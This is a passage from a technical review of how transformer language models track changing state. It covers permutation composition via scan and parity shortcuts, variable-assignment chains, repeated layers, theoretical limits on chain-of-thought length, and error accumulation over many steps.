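Splitting off the parity makes the scan more complicated, because the position of one object is not enough to combine two blocks of updates. Suppose the earlier block moves the third object to position 1, and the later block leaves whatever is in position 3 in place. The later block might change nothing, leaving the third object in position 1, or it might swap the first two positions, moving the object to position 2. The network needs the later block's parity to distinguish these cases. Li and colleagues do not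 specify how the networks handle this step. They suspect a brittle method, perhaps one that relies on heuristics or memorized cases, and parity-first networks do generalize worse.

### What decides which algorithm a network learns

Li and colleagues varied the model family, size, starting weights and order of the data. Besides Pythia, they used GPT-2, an older family of language models. The family and starting weights mattered most, while size made little difference. Intermediate training could override their effects.

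| Starting point | Mechanism learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or untrained | roughly half of each |
| Pythia, pretrained on text | mostly the scan |
| Pythia, untrained | mostly parity first |
| Either family, untrained, then trained on topic-model text | always the scan |
| Either family, untrained, then trained on parity | parity first |
| Pythia, pretrained on text, then trained on parity | parity first |

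Topic-model text consists of the six permutations of three objects, in documents that mix four topics. Each topic favours certain permutations, and one produces 321 about 85 percent of the time. The network learns to predict the next permutation, which does not involve composing them, but every network that started untrained and learned this task first went on to learn the scan. A second set of topics had the same effect, while documents of random permutations had none, so familiarity with the symbols cannot explain the effect. Li and colleagues do not offer an explanation. The effect of parity training is easier to understand, since it gives the network a ready-made first step.

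Pythia encodes positions differently from GPT-2, runs attention and the MLP block in parallel, and uses separate matrices to read tokens and to output them. No experiment shows which of these differences matters. For the shares in the table, Li and colleagues classified most of the networks after 10,000 training steps by the lengths at which their accuracy on parity and on the complete state fell off, instead of running the full analysis. They could do this because scan networks improve on parity and the state together, while parity-first networks learn the parity of all 100 states before they learn the states themselves.

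They also tried to discourage the parity shortcut by starting with short sequences, where it might be less useful. The networks trained on the first 10 tokens of each sequence, then 25, then 50, then all 100. Two of five GPT-2 networks learned the scan and three learned parity first, about the same split as without this curriculum. All five learned to handle 25 tokens. The two types differed only when training moved on to 50 tokens, which the scan networks could handle and the parity networks could not.

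Pretraining had the opposite effect when the updates were English sentences such as "Swap positions 2 and 3." In the final version of the study, a pretrained Pythia network showed the parity-first pattern, while an untrained one showed something closer to the plain scan. The wording may be responsible. With three objects, every swap is odd and every rotation is even, so a network that already knows the words can infer the parity from the verb. The patching evidence is weaker here because sentences about swaps and rotations have different numbers of tokens, so a patch can cover more updates in one text than in another.

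### Where the networks fail

The networks were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, 100 updates, and then accuracy dropped steeply. Li and colleagues define the cutoff as the length at which accuracy falls below 98 percent. Scan networks have the same cutoff for parity (whether the arrangement is odd or even) and for the complete state. In parity-first networks, the parity cutoff is much later than the state cutoff, so at lengths between the two, the network still predicts parity reliably but not the full arrangement.

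An ideal scan with one round per layer could cover $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ updates in 12 layers, about 40 times the length at which these networks fail. But a real transformer may need several layers for one round. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula guarantees only two updates for 12 layers, while the line they fitted to networks trained on A5 gives about 55. A cutoff near 100 is high for a trained network of this depth, though the comparison is rough because their networks had no pretraining and they used a 95 percent threshold.

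Training is a likely cause of the rest of the gap. Seven rounds are enough for 100 updates, since $2^7 = 128$, so training on sequences of up to 100 updates does not reward a network for learning an eighth. Longer sequences also contain positions the network has not seen. Unfamiliar positions cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on longer sequences even when the position codes were familiar.

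Success at 100 updates, or even at 4,096, does not contradict the impossibility results, which only rule out a network that works at every length. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) similarly counts the networks of Li and colleagues among the clever solutions that come from training models of limited depth on sequences of a specific length. The drop near 100 updates is not evidence for the impossibility results either, because the networks for three objects also have a cutoff, even though a constant-depth solution exists for three objects.

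*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports an even sharper drop in smaller networks. Its transformers had two or six layers and were trained on 10,000 strings of 1 to 40 updates, with the correct state given at every position. At lengths of 100 or more, they solved at most three strings in a thousand, even on the smaller groups tested. An LSTM, a common type of RNN, made no mistakes on those groups. However, the transformers were baselines for the paper's own method and were trained on about a hundredth as many sequences as Li and colleagues used, so their failure may partly reflect a lack of data.

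### The role of labels at every position

Li and colleagues trained their networks with labels giving the correct state after every update, which ordinary text hardly ever provides. These labels make the task much easier because they include the answers for one, two and three updates, so the network can learn to combine short sequences before long ones. They also reward the network for keeping a correct state at every position, which is one of the things the probes are later used to test for.

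Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much such labels matter. They searched for the smallest number of training sequences from which a network could learn to add numbers modulo $m$, trying 15 combinations of learning rate and random seed for each training set size. A six-layer transformer trained only on the final answer learned parity, the case $m = 2$, for sequences of up to 10 bits but not for sequences of up to 20. When it was also given the running parity as a label at every position, it learned parity for sequences of up to 20 and 30 bits as well. The mechanism that Li and colleagues found may therefore depend on labels that a language model does not get from its usual training data. Li and colleagues' test with English sentences is some evidence against this, because those networks had to give only the final arrangement,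 at the last full stop, and still showed signs of a scan.

It is uncertain whether models trained only on text use a scan. According to MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios*, the team plans to study models without the additional training, on tasks such as tracking code and following stories. In the box stories that Tang and colleagues studied, pretrained models collected the relevant information at the last token instead of building up the state step by step.

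### Separate solutions for separate lengths

A steep drop just beyond the training length raises the suspicion that transformers learn each length separately. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this by comparing two costs. One is the number of sequences needed to learn all lengths from 2 to $L$ together, $N_{\text{joint}}$. The other is the sum of the numbers needed by separate networks that each learn a single length, $N_n$. Their ratio is the *sharing factor*,

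$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}} .$$

If training on one length helps with the others, joint training is more efficient and $\kappa$ is well above 1. If the model has to learn each length from scratch, $\kappa$ is around 1.

For addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, the transformer's sharing factor was about 1 or lower with every kind of label. It was lowest, at 0.28, when the transformer wrote out the running totals as a chain of thought after reading the whole input. The network learned length 5 or length 10 alone from about 30 sequences, but needed 1,100 to learn all lengths from 2 to 10 together. The LSTM and a linear RNN with full, token-dependent matrices had factors far above 1 when trained on either the final answer or a label at every position. Mamba was only slightly better than the transformer with those labels. The networks with high sharing factors were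 also the ones that kept working on sequences longer than those in training.

The number of sequences needed to learn parity shows how large the difference is. All the networks in the table were trained with a label at every position, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

| Longest sequence | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, all sequences of that length | 16 | 121 | 644 | 1,200 |
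| Transformer, mixed lengths | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, mixed lengths | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Longer sequences give the LSTM more examples of the same step, so two of them can be enough for training. The transformer needs more sequences as they get longer. It also needs about ten times as many when lengths up to 30 are mixed as when all sequences have 30 bits, which suggests that it learns little about longer sequences from shorter ones.

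Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn largely isolated solutions for each length. But their sharing factor measures how hard learning is and does not show what is inside the trained network. A value slightly below 1 could arise even if the solutions did not interfere with one another. In a mixed set with lengths from 2 to 10, only one sequence in nine has the full length, so if the longest sequences are the hardest to learn, joint training has to include many easier ones to get enough of them. The chain-of-thought result is harder to explain this way, because lengths 5 and 10 were about equally easy to learn.

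The same doubling pattern appears across positions in the scan networks of Li and colleagues, so they do not look like a collection of 100 unrelated solutions. But a scan can take a lot of training to learn even when positions share a solution. Every round uses the same table of products, but a transformer has separate weights in each layer and has to learn the table again for each round. Sequences of up to 64 updates need only six rounds, so training on them does not teach a seventh. An RNN applies the same weights at every step, so it has to learn the table only once.

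If separate weights are the problem, running the same layers repeatedly should help. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) finds that it does, and that larger fixed-depth transformers do not improve as much. The benefit depends on how the input represents the operations and their positions, and results are best when each operation is a single unit. Repeating the layers more times at test time extends the benefit to longer sequences, but accuracy still falls toward chance on much longer ones.

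## Controlled experiments: following chains of variable assignments

Unlike in a permutation problem, where every update affects the answer, most lines in a program may be irrelevant to the variable in question, so the network first has to find the relevant ones. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on short programs of this kind. For thousands of training steps, it relied on a crude rule about the first lines, then it learned to pass the right number from line to line along a chain of assignments. Part of the earlier rule remains in the finished network.

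### The programs

Each program has 17 lines, and every character is one token. Each of the first 16 lines assigns a letter either a digit, with a probability of 30 percent, or an earlier variable. The first line always assigns a digit because there is no earlier variable. The last line is a query such as `#z:`, which the network must complete with the value of `z`.

Most chains would be short if each were equally likely to be extended. The researchers therefore weighted the choice of which chain to extend by the cube of its length, so a chain of three assignments was 27 times as likely to be extended as a single assignment. They picked the query variable in the same way, and discarded programs as needed to make chains of one, two, three and four hops equally common. The programs also contain long distractor chains, some of which branch off from the chain that leads to the answer. In early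 trials with simpler programs, networks could succeed by associating the answer with the longest chain.

The network has 37.8 million parameters and trained on 450,000 programs for 15 epochs. It learned by predicting each next character, without the intermediate-step labels that Li and colleagues used to train their permutation networks.

This task involves changes of state only if a program can assign the same variable twice, and Wu and colleagues don't say whether it can. Their grammar allows any letter on the left of any line, and if the generator picked letters independently, only about one program in 400 would have 16 different letters there. However, they describe a program as a graph in which each variable is one node with one path to a number, which only makes sense if variables keep their values. The short programs they print also assign each letter only once. None of their analyses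 deals with an overwritten value, so the experiment is evidence about pointer following and leaves open how the network would handle updates.

### Three phases of training

Accuracy rose in two jumps, the first after about 800 training steps and the second after about 14,000.

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | the answer is a digit |
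| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% after the first jump | output the digit on line 1, or the one on line 2 if there is one |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99.9% by the end | follow the chain from the query |

Long chains tend to start early because they need more lines, so a rule based on the first two lines can get more than half the programs right. In the second phase, the network solved over 90 percent of the programs whose answer was on line 1 and about 65 percent of those whose answer was on line 2. It was slower to learn one-hop programs, which look the easiest, because their answer can be on any line.

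Wu and colleagues trained the network with six different random seeds and saw the same three phases each time. They also trained a network on programs that left out a tenth of the possible variable-number pairs. It did just as well on programs containing those pairs, so memorized pairs cannot explain the final accuracy.

### A three-hop program, layer by layer

Suppose a program contains the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, scattered among others, and ends with `#z:`. To trace the 8, the researchers patched in vectors from a copy of the program that had a different digit in its place. Patching changed the answer only at the right-hand sides of the three lines, the `z` in the query and the colon after it.

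Patching individual attention heads showed which ones move the number. The researchers did this only for programs whose answer comes after line 2, where the early rule fails. In their notation, 6.5 is head 5 of layer 6. Applied to the example, the results give this route:

| Movement of the 8 | Heads |
|---|---|
| from `b = 8` to `q = b` | 6.5 and, less strongly, 7.7 |
| on to `z = q`, and from there to the `z` in the query | mainly 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
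| from the query variable to the colon, where the answer comes out | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, so the network does not have a completely separate mechanism for each hop.

To follow a hop, the model has to match the `b` in `q = b` to the line that defined `b`. Wu and colleagues found that the vector at the right-hand side of a line stores the number and the variable name in separate parts. They trained sparse classifiers to pick out 10 directions that encode numbers and 26 that encode names, then swapped only those directions between two programs. The output changed as expected in 92 percent of cases for numbers and 87 percent for names. The model can thus match a later `b` to the name stored at the line `b = 8` and copy the number stored with it.

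This mechanism should preserve a copied value when the original variable is later reassigned. In the earlier example `a = 1`, `b = a`, `a = 2`, the second line would correctly store 1 because it can receive a value only from the line before it. A query about `a` would be harder because two lines would carry the same label, and an attention head would have to select the later one.

### The early rule in the finished network

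If the answer to a program with two or more hops is on line 1, the model copies the number directly to the final colon in the first layer instead of passing it along the chain. Patching the colon just after this step changed the answer in more than 80 percent of cases throughout training. The rule for line 2 had an effect only early in training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the chain mechanism developed on top of the line-1 rule and overrides it only when needed. They do not identify what triggers the override.

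The leftover rule makes the network less robust than its test score suggests. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, the network remained accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. An ordinary test set would not reveal this weakness, because its programs are all the same length.

### Hop by hop, or pointer doubling?

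The number appears to move one hop at a time, with each hop in a later layer than the one before. In pointer doubling, each line would also replace its pointer with one to a more distant line. The patching results favour hop-by-hop movement, but they only weakly distinguish it from pointer doubling.

One reason is that the chains are short. With either method, the number reaches the second line of the chain after one round and the third after two. The methods first differ at the fourth line, which doubling reaches in the same round as the third. But in four-hop programs, the patching signal disappears after the second line of the chain. The network still solves at least 99.6 percent of these programs, since they make up a quarter of the data and its overall accuracy is above 99.9 percent. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker signals on longer chains to the difficulty of tracking those chains,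 which fits poorly with such high accuracy. Alternatively, the number may take several routes at once, in which case patching a single position would not be enough to change the answer.

The patches also come from programs that differ from the original only in the root number. If the line `z = q` picked up a pointer to `b` in an early layer, as it would in pointer doubling, the pointer would be the same in both programs and the patch could not reveal it. A better test would change a middle link, for example from `q = b` to `q = c`, and check whether the vector at `z = q` carries the new name before any number reaches it.

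Results on longer chains give a reason to doubt that the network always moves one link at a time. Wu and colleagues tested it on chains of up to 13 hops, and accuracy stayed high unless the answer was on one of the first lines. Passing a number over 13 links one by one takes 13 rounds of attention, but the network has only 12 layers, so it either combines some links or gets the answer another way. If the test programs still had 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain would leave only three other lines. At most four digits would then appear in the whole program, and picking the right one takes much less computation than following every link.

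### Why the mechanism appears late

The network learned within 800 steps that the answer is a digit, but took more than 14,000 to begin following chains. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) propose a general reason for such delays: predictable tokens, such as `=` and `;`, dominate early training and slow the learning of links between variables.

Their argument has two parts. The first concerns the *gradient*, which determines how far each training step moves each weight. Near a good solution, the gradient in a given direction is proportional to the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the error rises on either side of the minimum. If syntax corresponds to steep directions and variable links to flat ones, the ratio of their gradients is roughly

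$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{syn}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{sem}} \rVert} \approx \frac{\lambda_{\text{syn}}}{\lambda_{\text{sem}}} \sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{syn}}}{m_{\text{sem}}}} ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature and $m$ the number of directions of each kind. The second part concerns attention. A head that puts nearly all its weight on an equals sign has little left for the line that defines the variable, and the gradient that would raise that line's score is proportional to the weight it already has. That weight is about $e^{-(s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{sem}})}$, where $s$ stands for the two attention scores. A gap of 5 between the scores leaves 0.7 percent of the weight, and a gap of 10 leaves 0.005 percent.

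The attention formula follows from how softmax works. The rest assumes that syntax has the steeper directions, that the initial error is spread evenly over all directions, and that the error signal is unrelated to random variation in context. Zhao and Du measured curvature in a fully trained model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A small change to the weights raised the loss by about 1.4 in a syntactic direction and by less than 0.2 in a semantic one. But the theory concerns the beginning of training, when the weights are far from any minimum, so this measurement cannot confirm that the syntactic directions were steeper then.

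Small transformers trained on programs such as `LET v1 = 5; RETURN v1` provide more direct evidence. They learned faster when the researchers blocked gradients to the embeddings of syntax tokens or removed those tokens from the text, and slower when the researchers added noise to the gradients of variable tokens. The blocking experiment supports the theory best, since noise would slow almost any kind of learning and removing tokens also shortens the text. All the reported runs used the same random seed.

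The theory also predicts that heads learn to point to the previous link in a chain before they learn to point directly to the final value. Zhao and Du derive this by assuming that training data contain far more examples of a type of link than of any particular value. To test it, they examined published training checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. They chose the head that attended most strongly to the correct earlier item at the end of training, then mapped its attention at steps 1,000, 20,000 and 143,000. In prose such as "The Alpha is the Bravo", the head pointed to the previous item at all three checkpoints. In code such as `a = 42; b = a;`, the pattern emerged later and remained weaker.

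These maps fit the prediction only loosely. In prose, step-by-step pointing was already present at step 1,000, which does not look like a long delay. Zhao and Du suggest that code differs because of stronger competition from syntax, but also because it made up a smaller share of the training data, which would explain the difference without any competition. Each item in the probes refers to the one just before it, so a head that always attends to the previous item would produce the same diagonal pattern without matching any names. By step 143,000, the head in the prose test also attended more to the first item. Zhao and Du interpret this as information gathered over several hops, though pretrained transformers often attend heavily to the first token regardless of its content.

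They also tracked how well Pythia-160M's attention aligned with an ideal link between a variable's use and its source. Alignment was near zero at first, spiked at step 5,000, fell back, and rose steadily from step 20,000. The curve is hard to interpret because the main text defines the measure from the gradients and the appendix defines it from the weights. A rise would show what training was pushing towards if the measure used gradients, but only what the model had learned so far if it used weights.

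The theory only partly fits the network of Wu and colleagues. That network had learned what kind of token to output by step 800, but it stayed on the second plateau for thousands more steps. During this time, the harder rule was competing with a rule for retrieving a number from the first lines, not with the prediction of punctuation. A broader theory that any easy rule can slow the learning of a harder one would cover this case, but the experiments with syntax tokens do not test that broader theory.

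### Fine-tuning the heads that link variables

Zhao and Du used their theory to design a training method. In two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they found the eight heads that attend most strongly from a variable's use to its definition. They then added a penalty that applies unless these heads' attention to the definition exceeds their attention to randomly chosen tokens by a set margin. The task was to fill in a missing variable name in real code, such as the `b` in `return a + b`. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a method that sharpens attention without specifying which tokens it should focus on.

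| Model and language | No fine-tuning | Ordinary | Sharper attention | Zhao and Du |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Python | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.351 | 0.362 |
| Llama, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.323 | 0.333 | 0.344 |
| Qwen, Python | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Qwen, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.884 |

In every row, the new method improves the score at least twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning does, but sharper attention alone produces more than half of each gain. Disabling the eight selected heads lowered Llama's Python score from 0.335 to 0.265, while disabling eight random heads lowered it to 0.295, so the selected heads contribute to the task.

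To fill in a missing name, a model must find a suitable variable nearby, but it does not have to follow a chain of assignments or work out the variable's value. The training labels also treat the first appearance of a name as its definition and all later ones as uses, so if a program overwrites a variable, the penalty still directs the attention heads to the original definition. The gains show that training can strengthen links between names, but they are not direct evidence that a model can track values that change.

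### Computation graphs and repeated layers

The 13-hop test raised the question of what happens when a chain is longer than the network is deep. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, avoid the limit by running the same block of layers repeatedly. Their problems also require arithmetic. A program might set $x_7 = 20$, $x_{42} = 2$ and $x_{88} = 6$, then define

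$$x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}, \qquad x_{91} = x_{42} + x_{88}, \qquad x_{101} = x_{23} \times x_{91} ,$$

with all results modulo 23. The values are 22, 8 and 15. The network has to compute every variable, and a single error makes the whole answer wrong.

Each run of the block computes the variables one level deeper in the graph. In this example, the first run covers the given numbers, the second $x_{23}$ and $x_{91}$, and the third $x_{101}$. Training enforces this order by checking, after run $t$, the values of all variables up to level $t$. To keep errors from building up, the network converts its vectors after each run into discrete symbols, such as a variable name and a value, and then back into vectors. The researchers also corrupted some stored values at random during training, so that the network learned to repair them.

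All the networks trained on graphs of up to 32 variables. The approximate results on larger graphs were:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| answer only, with or without repeated layers | fails beyond small graphs, even within the training sizes |
| written intermediate steps | nearly perfect up to 32 variables, deteriorates rapidly beyond about 40 |
| repeated layers with a check after every run | better than written steps, but declines slowly as graphs grow |
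| the same, with discrete symbols and error repair | nearly perfect up to 128 variables |

Repeated layers alone were not enough. The successful network was also trained with a label for every intermediate value and had a built-in format that separates names from values. The result shows that a transformer can learn a method that works on graphs four times as large as those in training, but not that it would learn this method from ordinary text or code.

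Altabaa and colleagues used causal interventions to work out how a version with two layers per block works. At the last token of the equation for $x_{23}$, heads in the first layer copy the names $x_7$ and $x_{42}$, which they find by their relative position in the equation. Heads in the second layer use these names to find where the text first gives each variable's value, and copy the values, 20 and 2. The final MLP block adds them using combinations of waves such as $\cos(2\pi a(x+y)/23)$, which repeat every 23 steps and so produce the remainder automatically. Liu and colleagues had noted that units with a periodic function would make remainders easy to compute. Here, training produced the periodic behaviour in an ordinary MLP block.

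As in the network of Wu and colleagues, a head matches a name and copies a value forward. Their network had to learn to separate names from numbers during training, but here the researchers built in the separation. The number of runs grows in proportion to the depth of the graph, whereas pointer doubling needs only a logarithmic number of rounds. But doubling works only because a reference to a reference can be replaced by a single reference. Substituting one formula into another, however, produces a longer formula. In the example, $x_{101}$ becomes $(x_7 + x_{42})(x_{42} + x_{88})$. A vector of fixed size soon becomes too small to hold such expressions, so it makes more sense to compute the values level by level.

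Each variable in these graphs gets a value only once, so searching for the first place where it appears with a value finds its correct value. If a program later overwrote $x_7$, the same search would return the old value.

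## Models that write the state down as they go

Altabaa and colleagues had to build a loop into their network so that it could process a computation one level at a time. A language model that writes out intermediate steps already has such a loop, because each token it writes returns the result of the last layer to the first layer as input to the next forward pass. If the model writes down the state after each update, each pass has to apply only one update, however many there are.

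### Five swaps, with and without written states

Suppose a row of objects starts as A B C D E, and someone swaps positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 4 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 3 and 5. A model that has to answer immediately must work out the final order in one pass. It can do this by merging adjacent swaps in pairs. The first two swaps become the permutation 41325, meaning that the object in position 1 moves to position 4, the object in position 2 moves to position 1, and so on. The next two become 32154. A second round merges these into 53124, and a third adds the last swap to give 35124. A is therefore in position 3, B in 5, C in 1, D in 2 and E in 4.

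A model that writes down each state takes five passes:

| Pass | Latest state in the text | Update | State the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D E | swap 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | B A C D E | swap 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| 3 | B D C A E | swap 4 and 5 | B D C E A |
| 4 | B D C E A | swap 1 and 3 | C D B E A |
| 5 | C D B E A | swap 3 and 5 | C D A E B |

The written method is also simpler to learn. There are 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so one lookup table with 1,200 entries covers every pass. The scan may have to combine any two permutations, so each round needs a table with 14,400 entries. But the written method is slower. For 1,000 swaps, it needs 1,000 passes, one after another, while the scan needs 10 rounds within one pass.

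### How many written steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on $n$ updates by writing $n+1$ tokens. One set of weights works at every length, even for composing permutations in S5, which no fixed-depth transformer can do in a single pass unless TC0 = NC1.

An MLP block can apply an update once it has the update and the previous state. The harder part is finding the right update in the text. When the third state is due, one attention head spreads its attention evenly over a start marker and the states written since, and obtains the number 1/3. The third update has computed 1/3 from its own position in the same way. But attention favours large products, so a query of 1/3 would match best with the first update, whose number is 1. The proof therefore turns each number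 $x$ into a vector of length 1,

$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\; 1,\; -x,\; -1)}{\sqrt{2(x^2+1)}} .$$

The product of two such vectors is 1 if the numbers are equal and smaller otherwise, so the head selects the third update.

This requires averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision and a slightly unusual form of normalization, which rescales a chosen part of the residual stream instead of all of it. Merrill and Sabharwal also determine what transformers can do with other numbers of written steps:

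| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| about $\log n$ | at most the problems solvable with about $\log n$ bits of memory |
| about $n$ | all finite automata, and everything a Turing machine can do in about $n$ steps |
| any polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Tracking a fixed number of objects takes no more than $n$ steps, but extra steps do help on problems whose state can grow. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that transformers can solve more problems with $n^{1.01}$ written steps than with $n$. Earlier results had only separated $n$ steps from $n^9$. The proof narrows this gap by padding inputs with blank symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input length.

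### When fewer steps are not enough

Written steps take time and cost money, so it matters whether a model can leave some out. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers in which each head attends to a single token. To simulate any given finite automaton, these transformers need either no written steps or a number that grows in proportion to the input. The automata that require none are those that constant-depth circuits can simulate without threshold gates. Among word problems, these are the two lower levels of the hierarchy, where programs write variables once or overwrite them with constants. Programs that update a variable from its own value, or swap variables, require written steps.

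Although every bit affects parity and each head sees only one, this result needs a proof because the token a head selects can depend on the whole input. For example, a single head can check whether all bits are 1 by attending to a 0 if there is one. The proof shows that fixing a small share of the input can restrict where the heads attend, so that each internal vector depends on only a few of the remaining positions. If the model writes few tokens, fixing a few more positions determines all of those tokens and therefore the answer, even though the parity still depends on the bits that haven't been fixed.

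The bound still allows a model to shorten its chain of thought by a constant factor. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and gave them only every $k$-th running parity. The networks succeeded when $k$ was at most about 3. Replacing the parities with filler dots helped much less, even when there were more dots than bits. A dot gives the network another position to compute at, but it carries no result back to the first layer.

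The lower bound for parity comes partly from the restriction to hard attention, since heads that average can solve all soluble problems by counting. But training rarely finds such sensitive solutions for long inputs. When the model writes down the running parity, each step depends on only two symbols, the previous parity and the next bit. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic kind of transformer could learn to solve such problems with far fewer written steps.

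*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) limits the flow of information instead. Its model of a transformer, called BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle), splits the text at an arbitrary point. To produce one token, the part after the split can use only a fixed number of bits summarizing the earlier part and a fixed number of individual tokens from it. Under these limits, deciding whether most of $n$ bits are 1 requires a number of written tokens at least proportional to $n$, because a fixed-size summary cannot hold the count. Parity requires no written tokens, because a one-bit summary is enough.

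The same reasoning makes S5 easy in this model, since 7 bits are enough to encode any of the 120 arrangements. BAPO puts no limit on the computation within each part, so it measures how much information has to cross the cut, not how many steps must happen in sequence. Its lower bounds therefore don't apply to swaps. For S5, Tomlinson and colleagues cite an earlier result that a transformer with logarithmic precision stays within TC0 when it writes about $\log n$ steps. If TC0 ≠ NC1, S5 therefore needs more steps than that.

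BAPO is more informative about pointer following. Suppose a table gives the next place for each of $n$ places, and the model must make $k$ hops from the first. If $k$ grows with $n$, the model cannot do this in one step. But $k$ written tokens are enough, because each token records the place reached so far and the next pass has to look up only one entry. Following a chain of eight hops in a 1,000-line program therefore takes eight written tokens. Tracking 1,000 swaps takes about 1,000 tokens, or a few hundred if the model skips some states.

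Tomlinson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on three problems that are hard in their model, including finding the majority value among up to 101 bits. With reasoning on, it was almost perfect, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the input size. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell to chance. When they turned off the hidden reasoning and asked for a visible count of the ones, GPT-5.2 often did not count step by step or jumped to a wrong total. So a model may fail to use a method it can carry out.

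### Inside a network that writes its states

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the parts of a network that compute each new state. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network on A5 and on the two soluble groups with 60 members that Merrill and colleagues had used. The input lists all the updates, and the network then writes the states one by one. It learned all three groups at lengths where a transformer with the same number of layers failed when it did not write the states. Adding filler tokens or repeating layers postponed that failure but did not prevent it.

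The researchers patched one component at a time between prompts that lead to different states. Patching had the largest effect in the first MLP block at the position of the current update, and in the last few MLP blocks at the position of the latest written state. Attention heads carry the update to the latter position, though patching individual heads had little effect. The final MLP block alone accounted for 72 percent of the increase in the correct state's score. So the text holds the state between steps, and the late MLP blocks compute the next state.

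To see how they do so, Zhang and colleagues examined individual neurons, the units inside an MLP block. A group with 60 members has 3,600 pairs of a previous state and an update, and exactly 60 of these lead to each new state. For each neuron, the researchers took the 60 pairs to which it contributed most and compared them with the 60 pairs that lead to each state. They could assign 90 percent of the neurons in the final MLP block to a state this way, and for 15.5 percent the two sets of pairs were identical.

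The 90 percent is less impressive than it looks. A match of only 12 pairs out of 60 was enough to assign a neuron, although chance would give about one. The measure of contribution also multiplies a neuron's activity by how strongly it promotes the state that the pair leads to. A neuron that was equally active for all pairs but promoted one state would therefore match perfectly. A second test avoids this problem by considering only which neurons are active. For two prompts with active sets $N$ and $N'$, the overlap is

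$$\frac{|N \cap N'|}{|N \cup N'|} .$$

At each step, the value was close to 1 when the prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states, even if the prompts were otherwise similar. This is the expected result if the network has learned the automaton's states.

#### Skipped states, wrong states and longer sequences

Real explanations often leave out steps, so the researchers also trained networks on texts with some states omitted at random. Probes could then read the next three states, each in a later layer than the one before. When the researchers suppressed the next state inside the network, the one after it disappeared as well. The network therefore still applied the skipped updates one at a time, using successive layers in place of written tokens. This small-scale version of the sequential algorithm explains why a network can skip only a few states.

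A wrong state in the text had an effect only if it was the most recent one. In that case, the network produced the correct next state only 1.7 percent of the time. A perfect automaton would do no better from a wrong state, because applying the same permutation to two different arrangements always gives two different results. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat the low accuracy as a weakness.

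Training on texts with such errors raised the accuracy to 89.6 percent. The network had learned to use its internal vectors from the previous step, which still contained the correct state, instead of the false state in the text. When the researchers blocked access to those vectors in the final layer, a probe could no longer find the correct next state. The researchers had inserted these errors themselves, however. If the network makes the mistake, the vectors from the previous step are likely to be wrong too, so the same method may not help.

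Writing the state down did not make the network reliable on sequences longer than those it was trained on. A network trained on up to 20 updates was 99 percent accurate at 20, but 53 percent at 23, 24 percent at 24 and zero at 30, while an LSTM made no errors. A small, constant error rate cannot produce such a steep drop between 20 and 24 updates, and the rule for updating the state is the same at both steps. The network may be failing to find the 24th update, a problem that Merrill and Sabharwal's vectors solve in theory. Zhang and colleagues do not establish the cause.

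### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of all the others, it completes $t$ steps without an error with probability $p^t$. For 99.9 percent accuracy and 1,000 steps, this is

$$0.999^{1000} = e^{1000 \ln 0.999} \approx e^{-1.0005} \approx 0.37 .$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length at which the success rate falls to $s$, which is $\ln s / \ln p$. Small improvements in accuracy then make a large difference:

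| Accuracy per step | Flawless after 100 steps | Flawless after 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Whether one error makes the final answer wrong depends on the updates. With permutations, a wrong arrangement stays wrong unless a second error undoes the first. If a variable holds a wrong value and the program later overwrites it with a constant, the error disappears.

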